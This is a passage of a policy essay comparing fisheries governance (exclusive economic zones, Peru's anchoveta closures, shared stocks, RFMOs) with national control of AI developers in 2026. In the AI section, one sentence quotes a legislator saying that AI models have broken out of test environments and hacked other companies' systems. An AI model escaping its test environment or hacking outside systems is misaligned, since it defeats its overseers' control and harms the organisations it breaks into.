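*Global Marine Fishing across Space and Time* (2020) covers a much longer period, from 1950 to 2014. Its data include estimates of unreported catches, and it applies today's boundaries to earlier years, so readers can compare the same waters before and after governments claimed them. Over the whole period, countries took 73% of the world's catch from their own waters and 13% from the waters of countries they border.

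The rest of the catch came from the high seas and the waters of more distant countries. This distant catch peaked in 1973 and has since made up between 9% and 21% of the world total each year. That was before the United States, Canada and Britain claimed their 200-mile zones, so the zones were probably not the only reason for the decline. Distant-water fleets had already depleted some of their best grounds. Off Newfoundland, for instance, the cod catch peaked in 1968.

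The study also gives the value, in 2010 dollars, of the catch within 200 miles of shore at the start and end of the period. The distant countries' catch is this total minus the catch of the coastal states and their neighbours.

| Who took the catch | 1950 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal states in their own waters | $25.9 billion (88%) | $127.1 billion (81%) |
| Neighbouring countries | $1.5 billion (5%) | $17.4 billion (11%) |
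| Distant countries | $2.1 billion (7%) | $12.0 billion (8%) |

Distant countries had about the same share in 2014 as in 1950, before the great expansion of factory trawlers. The zones therefore seem to have helped reverse that expansion rather than raise coastal states' share to a new high. Neighbouring countries' share doubled.

These figures count foreign-owned boats under a local flag, like those in Argentina and Senegal, as local. They also do not distinguish fleets that pay for access from those that fish without paying, a difference that matters a great deal to Kiribati.

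### How closures in Peru backfired

Peru's zone is one of those that clearly affect foreign boats. Its anchoveta, a small fish that factories grind into meal, supports the world's largest fishery, about 8% of the global marine catch. Englander also studied how Peru manages its own boats there and found that a rule meant to protect young fish had left them worse off.

Catching young anchoveta does more damage to the future stock than catching adults, because the young have had less chance to grow and breed. But boats earn money by weight, so crews have little reason to avoid young fish. When catch reports show many young fish in an area, the government bans fishing there for three to five days. It imposed 410 of these bans between 2017 and 2019.

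The bans raised the total catch of young anchoveta by about 50%. Searching for fish is expensive, and every crew could learn from a closure announcement where somebody had just found some. Boats rushed to the area before the ban began, fished around its edges during the ban, and returned when the ban ended. The catch of young fish inside the closed areas fell during the bans, although that estimate is imprecise, and the increases nearby and afterwards were much larger.

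Englander used the boats' catch reports to identify areas the government might have closed, then compared those it did close with similar ones it left open. This was meant to separate the effect of a ban from the fact that fish were already there. Differences between boats support the explanation that closures reveal where the fish are. After a closure, boats that had fished in the area the day before, whose crews already knew where the fish were, caught only 0.7% more young fish, while boats that had not been there caught 87.5% more.

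Peru also limits the total catch, and boats reached that limit in four of the six seasons. In those seasons, extra fish caught near closures meant fewer caught elsewhere. The bans mainly changed which fish the boats took, and Englander estimates that this cost $38 million a year in lost exports.

Englander suggests announcing where boats are finding adult fish instead. A rough calculation puts the catch of young fish under that policy at 61 billion over the three years, compared with the actual 141 billion. This assumes that crews would respond to the new announcements as strongly as they did to the closures, which nobody has tested. The closures were very short, and boats in this fishery can reach a new area within hours, so the result is weak evidence against closing an area permanently.

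### Stocks that more countries share

The Gordon-Schaefer model predicts that a stock will shrink as more countries fish it independently. The University of British Columbia's *Management of exploited transboundary fish stocks requires international cooperation* puts the average catch of species that cross national boundaries at 48 million tonnes a year, roughly half of the total marine catch. Three statistical studies have tested the model's prediction across many fisheries.

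McWhinnie (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries*, used FAO's ratings of fish stocks, which run from underexploited to depleted. McWhinnie counted the national zones where boats caught each species within a large region of the sea, and allowed for differences in price, climate, growth rate and national income. Salenius, whose model of the mackerel dispute appeared earlier, counted the countries fishing each stock, both in national zones and on the high seas. Liu and Molina (2021), in *The Persistent Transboundary Problem in Marine Natural Resource Management*, used maps of where each stock lives.

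| Study | Stocks | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McWhinnie | 208 | 1994 and 2002 | With five countries instead of one, a stock is 28% more likely to be overfished and 60% more likely to be depleted |
| Salenius, catch records | 1,292 | 1980–2014 | Doubling the number of countries raises the chance of collapse from 13.7% to about 14.9% |
| Salenius, stock estimates | 54 | 1990–2014 | Doubling the number of countries goes with about 18% less fish |
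| Liu and Molina | 213 | 1990–2018 | Shared stocks are smaller by 0.26 to 0.48 of the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield |

All the results point in the same direction, and the last is close to what the Gordon-Schaefer example predicts. In that example, a sole owner keeps the stock at 1.2 times the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Two countries keep it at 0.93 times that level and four at 0.72, reductions of 0.27 and 0.48 from the sole owner's stock. The close match is partly luck, since the example's costs were made up, but the size of the effect is at least believable.

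The number of countries fishing a stock may affect its condition, but the condition may also affect the number, since countries may join a fishery when fish are plentiful and leave when they become scarce. McWhinnie points out that this would make sharing look less harmful than it is, because healthy stocks would attract more countries. Liu and Molina largely avoid the problem because a stock's location does not depend on who chooses to fish it.

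McWhinnie's result is less secure than it appears in the table. It became statistically uncertain when McWhinnie counted only countries with at least 1% of the catch, and again when she looked only at changes within each stock between 1994 and 2002. Fish caught partly on the high seas were also in better condition than others, although one would expect the opposite where anyone may fish. McWhinnie suggests that their distance from shore and long migrations may have protected them.

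Salenius's large sample relies on catch records, in which a strict quota can look like a collapse. The smaller sample uses stock estimates, but its main result appears only when Salenius excludes stocks above twice the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Salenius excluded them because fishing down a very large stock is not necessarily bad management. When they are included, the link between the number of countries and the weight of fish becomes imprecise and changes direction.

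Liu and Molina studied only stocks with scientific assessments and some form of individual or group fishing rights. Sharing stocks between countries was harmful even among these relatively well-managed fisheries. The harm was greater when several countries each had a substantial part of the stock than when one country had most of it and so bore most of the losses from overfishing.

Liu and Molina estimate that the sea would contain 4 to 17 million tonnes more fish if none of these stocks were shared. Ten stocks, mainly large European ones, account for about 95% of that gain, so the figure mostly measures failed cooperation in Europe. The estimate is of fish in the water, but Liu and Molina compare it with the yearly catches of the United States and China, which makes it sound like a yearly loss.

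They think the harm is probably worse in unassessed fisheries. Shared stocks may well be in worse condition there, but so may stocks that a single country manages badly, and the gap between the two could be smaller than in assessed fisheries.

### Do the fisheries organisations help?

Governments set up RFMOs to deal with this problem. Salenius compared 268 stocks under eight RFMOs with 674 international stocks outside them, from 1950 to 2014, looking at how often stocks in each group collapsed before and after the RFMOs began work. A stock counted as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its earlier record.

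On average, regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs) made almost no difference to the chance that a fish stock would collapse. The result improved when Salenius left out the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which an earlier assessment had ranked lowest of these organisations. In the most demanding version of the test, the remaining RFMOs reduced the chance of collapse by 3.5 percentage points, which is large compared with the 9.2% average for stocks outside RFMOs. Three other versions gave smaller or less certain reductions.

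The better result is somewhat suspect because the earlier ranking was based partly on the condition of the stocks, so leaving out the organisation whose fish had done worst tends to make the rest look effective. But governments often create an RFMO when a stock is already in trouble, and a strict quota can make catch records look as if the stock has collapsed. Both would make RFMOs look worse than they are.

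Results for individual organisations were also mixed. They were favourable for the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, for example, but the data ended in 2014, when the mackerel stock peaked before a long decline.

Tuna now provide the best evidence in favour of RFMOs. FAO's 2025 review of the world's fish stocks, as summarised by the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, rated 87% of tuna and similar stocks as sustainable in 2021. FAO attributes this to the management plans that countries adopted through RFMOs. As with Pacific skipjack, however, it is difficult to know how much the plans contributed.

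### Fish stocks since the 1970s

According to FAO, overfishing has steadily worsened worldwide. FAO counts a stock as overfished, broadly speaking, when fishing has made it too small to produce the maximum sustainable yield.

| FAO estimate | Stocks overfished | Landings from sustainable stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10% | No figure |
| Late 1990s | 30% | No figure |
| 2025 review | 35.5% | 77.2% |
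| 2026 report | 37.6% | 72.6% |

McWhinnie quotes the two early figures. The third row comes from Global Seafood Alliance's *FAO’s most detailed fishery review shows positive trends and regional gaps*, which describes a review of 2,570 stocks. The last comes from Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The share rose fastest in the quarter-century when most zones were created and coastal states were building up their own fleets, and it has risen more slowly since then.

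The latest increase is only two percentage points, small enough that a change in method may explain part of it. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC, 2026) notes that FAO used a new method for the 2026 report and covered more stocks.

Most landings still come from sustainable stocks. These stocks make up a larger share of landings than of the stock count, which gives a small local fishery the same weight as a huge one. FAO attributes the difference to better management of large, productive stocks, but part of it is arithmetic, since badly depleted stocks contribute less to landings.

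The share of sustainable stocks also varies greatly by region, from 45.7% to 100% in the 2026 report, according to MSC. World Fishing reports that effectively managed areas did far better than the global average in the 2025 review.

This gap is evidence that sustainable management works, but not proof, because countries with good management also tend to be richer and to have better data, and some have fewer neighbours to compete with. Wyke (2026) calls it "clear proof" in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, but was writing for MSC, which certifies fisheries as sustainable. Stronger evidence comes from stocks that recovered after a country tightened its rules, as Iceland's cod did after 1995 and many American stocks did after Congress required rebuilding plans. Liu and Molina also cite a 2020 study in which the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn and colleagues found that stocks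 with scientific assessments and intensive management were generally at or near their target size.

Manuel Barange of FAO told Mongabay that "the biggest problem is insufficient management of fisheries", though illegal fishing is easy to blame. Keeping foreign boats out does not solve that problem by itself, as Newfoundland showed. Zones that deter outsiders do not always have healthy fisheries. Englander's list of such zones includes both Iceland, whose cod recovered, and the Faroe Islands, which share the depleted mackerel.

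### Why nobody can compare the world without zones

The effect of 200-mile zones is hard to measure because coastal states did not adopt them at random. Most claimed them within a few years of one another, and those that claimed early often did so because foreign boats had already arrived. A simple comparison of early and late claimants would therefore mix the effect of the zone with the effects of whatever prompted the claim.

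The high seas, which remain outside every zone, are a poor comparison for judging the zones' effects. They contain different fish, cost more to reach, and have their own regional fisheries management organisations. Boats excluded from the zones moved there, so the high seas would look worse even if the zones had only shifted fishing from one place to another. Several Mediterranean countries waited decades to claim wide zones, but they are also a poor comparison because their sea is narrow and bordered by many countries, unlike most of the Atlantic or Pacific coast.

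Comparing the same waters before and after a zone was created is no easier, because boats, prices and the climate also changed. The Gordon-Schaefer model illustrates how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose ten countries fish a stock, and a unit of effort would earn twice its cost in an unfished sea. In the model, the stock settles at 55% of its unfished size. Better boats then raise those potential earnings to five times the cost, while a new zone cuts the number of countries to two.

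| | Countries fishing | Earnings in an unfished sea, as a multiple of cost | Stock left, % of unfished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the zone | 10 | 2 | 55 |
| After the zone | 2 | 5 | 47 |
| Same boats, no zone | 10 | 5 | 27 |

The stock has shrunk since the zone began and might now be classed as overfished in FAO's figures. Yet it is about 70% larger than it would have been without the zone.

The example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the better boats would have arrived without the zones. Canada and Iceland put public money into their fleets after they gained control of the fish, and investors expected large catches once the foreign boats had gone. If some of the better boats exist only because of the zones, the last row of the table makes a world without zones look worse than it would have been.

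## What the fishing record suggests about national control of AI

Companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) have some of the same reasons to hurry as fishing crews before a closure. A company that spends an extra month testing a new model may lose customers to a rival that does not, so each may rush even if all would prefer to go slower. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to the developers Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Meta and the chip maker Nvidia want to continue.

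Under one proposed remedy, which works like a fishing zone, each government would take authority over the developers in its own country. It could then hold them all to the same limits, which would end the race among them. Schiff (2026), a US senator from California, makes part of this argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wants independent monitors inside AI companies and says a law is needed to require them everywhere.

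### Earlier comparisons with the sea

Writers on AI policy compare AI with nuclear weapons more often than with the sea. A 2023 essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva criticized this and suggested ocean governance as a better guide. It compared the danger AI poses to people with the damage depleted fish stocks do to marine life. It warned that rules at sea can fail, as when the Royal Navy could not stop the slave trade across the South Atlantic. The essay does not discuss fishing zones or quotas. One reader objected that people use the ocean but did not create it. This difference matters because people could decide not to build a particular AI system.

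*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. It cites the UN Fish Stocks Agreement when discussing the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a serious danger before the science is certain. Some legal scholars have also drawn on the law of the sea, including the exclusive economic zone, when writing about states' authority over digital technology.

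Other work connects fisheries and AI without comparing how governments manage them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), researchers let AI agents fish a simulated lake under norms adapted from the FAO's code of conduct for fisheries. In *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), Zhivkoplias, Vadrot and Hentati Sundberg describe AI as a tool for managing the ocean.

None of these works addresses whether national control would end a race among AI developers, so the comparison below is an untested argument from the fishing cases. The numbers in its examples are invented.

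### What governments controlled by December 2026

In an order signed on 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the industry's term for the most advanced AI models, before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The framework is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised the details in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

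In practice the government has been less restrained. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both episodes and calls the result a de facto licensing system.

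Members of Congress want to put such powers into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |
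| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, make developers liable for some harm, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The last of these powers most resembles a catch limit. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into making a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

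Another bill addresses whether a developer could obey a halt order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

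The United States has also extended its controls on advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Like the Chinese draft, the rule restricts what foreigners can obtain but does not limit how fast domestic developers may move.

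### Does one authority hold the whole problem?

A national fishing zone works best when the whole stock lives inside it, as Icelandic cod mostly does. American and Chinese companies both develop advanced AI models, so AI is more like northeast Atlantic mackerel, which migrate through several countries' zones. Each government can control its own companies, but the overall pace of AI development also depends on what other governments decide.

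Authority is also split within the United States. California has its own law on frontier AI, the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The same month, Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that another bill was the best federal plan so far, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

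All three of the December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Divided authority is less of a problem here than it would be for a shared fish stock, because a US state can add to the federal limits but cannot excuse a developer from them. Developers would still face extra paperwork and perhaps conflicting demands.

### Can it keep outsiders out?

Foreign developers can benefit from American technology without crossing a border. They can rent American-designed chips in a third country's data centre or use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

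Both are harder to police than fishing. Patrols can spot a trawler from the air, but a developer collecting answers for training may look like an ordinary customer. Chips can also change hands after a legal sale. In early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

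Even effective exclusion would have a different result in AI. Once Iceland had closed its waters, British trawlers could not catch Icelandic cod anywhere else. A Chinese developer without American chips can still build models, though perhaps more slowly. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely. That would be a substantial delay, but Moonshot would still be competing.

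Fishing models give one reason to worry about a country restraining itself when it can't keep outsiders out. *Fisheries Management in Congested Waters* (2021) models China, Japan and South Korea in the East China Sea, where Chinese boats also fish illegally in South Korean waters. In the model, if South Korea cuts its quotas, China raises its own, and total fishing in South Korean waters falls by less than the cut. South Korea therefore sets its quotas too high there, so that its waters attract fewer illegal boats.

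Distillation could have the opposite effect. When one country leaves fish in the water, another can catch them. But if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, because they would have fewer new models to copy. How much they depend on distillation is disputed. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one unnamed American official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

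### Does it limit its own developers, or back them?

After 1977, Canada kept most foreign boats out and helped its own fleet grow. A government with authority over AI developers could do the same. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and also keep the United States "the global leader in AI". These aims can conflict, as protecting jobs and protecting cod did in Newfoundland. If they do, a government might set a limit loose enough to keep its developers ahead.

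The June order against Anthropic shows that the US government will sometimes stop a leading American company. But the models were back within three weeks, so the order was a short interruption rather than a lasting limit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a federal government that worries too much regulation would hold AI back and has opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier models.

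Developers also help write the rules. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the bill after similar complaints from safety advocates.

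Governments have good reason to consult AI companies, which know the technology best. But American fishing councils, where the industry held most of the seats, protected their stocks better once the law required them to follow scientific advice.

The SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, relies more on discretion. It would let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities and let the commerce secretary block a release. Canada's fisheries minister had similar discretion over cod in 1989 and used it to protect jobs. If the law instead required a government to act when a model failed a test, the government would find it harder to favor its own companies.

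The 18-month delay could even speed up the race for a while. Boat owners joined Alaska's halibut fishery ahead of the quotas, and a developer that expects a limit on growth has a similar reason to build as much as it can beforehand, especially if the limit starts from what it has already achieved. An AI regulator could set its baseline at an earlier date, as Alaska's managers did, but companies would still keep what they had learned since then.

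### Who keeps the gain from waiting?

The comparison with fishing is weakest on what a country gains from restraint. When Iceland leaves cod in its own waters, the fish grow and breed, and Icelandic boats catch more later. A country that slows its AI developers has no comparable resource that grows while it waits. It may avoid some accidents, but it may also lose business and influence to countries that don't slow down.

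Suppose a developer can release a model early by skipping safety tests. The early release brings in an extra $1,000 million, of which $600 million is taken from rivals at home, $300 million from rivals abroad and $100 million comes from new customers. It also adds expected damage of $300 million at home and $300 million in the rival country. If the developer pays for none of the damage, it will skip the tests.

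A government responsible for all the developers in its country would ignore the $600 million, which only moves from one domestic company to another. If there were no foreign rivals, it would weigh $100 million in new sales against $300 million in damage and make the developer wait. But with foreign rivals, it also counts the $300 million taken from them, so the country comes out $100 million ahead if the developer rushes.

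The table shows one country's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, when another government faces the same choice.

| | Other country waits | Other country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This country waits | 0 | −600 |
| This country rushes | +100 | −500 |

Each country is $100 million better off if it rushes, whatever the other does, but if both rush, each ends up $500 million worse off than if both had waited. National control has ended the race among companies at home but not the race between countries. Making developers liable for damage would not be enough here either. A developer that paid for all $600 million of damage would still gain $400 million by rushing, because most of its extra sales would be taken from other companies.

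If the expected damage at home were more than $400 million, each government would do better to wait, even if the other rushed. A government that takes the danger to its own people seriously enough therefore has a reason to slow its developers even if the other government does not. But if officials think a lead in AI has military value, they will value the gain from rushing at far more than the sales lost by waiting.

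Even if a government managed its own developers perfectly well by its own standards, their AI systems could still harm people abroad. Overfishing by one country mainly hurts others that use the same stock, but an AI system could harm people in a country that has no developers at all. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models have already broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Such an attack could also hit companies in other countries.

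### Copies and catch limits

Once one boat lands a fish, no other boat can catch it, but any number of people can use copies of the same AI model. Competition in AI is less wasteful than a race for a fixed catch because some of the spending produces better or cheaper models. A government that ended the AI race would give up some of those benefits and would have to judge whether the added safety was worth the loss.

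Copying also makes mistakes harder to reverse. Canada could close its cod fishery in 1992 and wait for the stock to recover, although recovery was slow. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy. A halt order or a kill switch would work only on systems that the developer still controls.

A regulator would also need a measurable quantity to limit. Fisheries managers count tonnes of fish, and their scientists estimate how many tonnes a stock can lose each year. Those estimates can be badly wrong, as they were off Newfoundland, but later surveys and catches can expose the error. Governments have not agreed on a unit for AI capability or an estimate of how much growth is safe.

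The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit either capabilities or inputs, and each kind of limit has a counterpart in fishing. A limit on inputs such as computing power resembles the Pacific islands' limit on fishing days. Inputs are relatively easy to count, but a fixed limit on them becomes looser as people learn to do more with each unit. The islands worry about this with boats that improve by perhaps 2% a year. If AI developers got twice as much out of the same computing power every year, the regulator would have to halve the limit every year to hold capabilities steady.

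A limit on capabilities would be closer to a catch limit because it targets the result. But it would depend on tests, and a model might do well on a test without being dangerous, or do badly and still be dangerous. If companies ran the tests, they would have a reason to report low scores, just as skippers have a reason to under-report their catch. Government evaluators inside the companies would reduce this problem, as NAFO's independent observers did on European boats after the Estai affair. But the evaluators still could not tell a government how much growth was too much.

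### Fewer deciders, or stronger rivals

The best argument for national control is that it reduces the number of parties who must agree. In the earlier fishing example, total rent rose steeply as the number of decision-makers fell. Nobody can calculate a similar gain for AI, and even two countries may get a poor result. But two governments can watch each other and negotiate more easily than a dozen companies can.

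Governments can also make promises that companies cannot. A treaty binds a state, which can then inspect companies and punish those that break the rules. Britain could settle with Iceland in 1976 because its government could keep most of the trawlers at home. According to The Brussels Times, Trump brought together technology executives in September 2026, and they signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. A foreign government would have little reason to slow its own developers in return for such an agreement.

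The main argument against national control is that it hands the race to governments, which have more money and more dangerous ways to compete. British trawler owners could not have sent frigates to Iceland themselves. A government that controls AI developers can fund them from taxes, cut off a rival's chips and put their models to military use. The mackerel dispute shows that capable governments can police their own fleets well and still fail to agree on a total catch.

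Governments are already competing in some of these ways, though they haven't taken full control of their AI developers. The chip rule and China's draft are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and neither includes an offer to slow down if the other side does. According to CSIS, international meetings on AI have turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, although there are signs of a consensus that developers should publish safety plans.

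National control could probably end much of the race among companies in one country if the government set a real limit and enforced it. It would do less about the race with foreign developers unless governments also made an agreement. Taking control could help governments reach one or give them more to fight over, and both have happened in fisheries.

### The call for a global framework

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a shared framework for managing AI risks. He wanted independent oversight of the framework and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, as The Express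 Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify the risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports his warning that armies are using AI to choose targets and that connecting AI to nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe".

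Unlike fishing, AI has no measurement that rival governments accept, and common tests would partly fill that gap. The countries that fish for mackerel have long had one in the advice from ICES, and they still catch too much. Agreement on the science is useful, but governments would still have to agree on what each must give up.

A year is very little time in the law of the sea, but governments set up most of the important fishing zones without waiting for the 1982 Convention. A few governments with advanced AI developers could likewise adopt the same tests and limits without a treaty, if each could see that the others were following them.

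Countries without such developers have other concerns. Guterres said countries differ in their ability to deal with the dangers and that those exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants at the summit proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Kenya took a similar position on fishing in 1972, when it wanted poorer countries to have a share of the fish, not just rules about catching them.

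But Kenya had a stronger bargaining position than most countries have over AI. Any state with a coast could claim a zone, and the law changed once enough of them had done so. Few countries have a frontier AI developer to control, so a hundred governments could adopt a framework and change little if the United States and China stayed out.

Those governments would still have some influence as customers and as hosts of data centres, because they could refuse to buy or host models that had not passed the common tests. The Pacific islands kept boats out of the nearby high seas by making this a condition of access to their zones, but those fleets had few other places to find as much tuna. An AI developer could more easily do without a few small markets, so the group would probably have to include some large ones.
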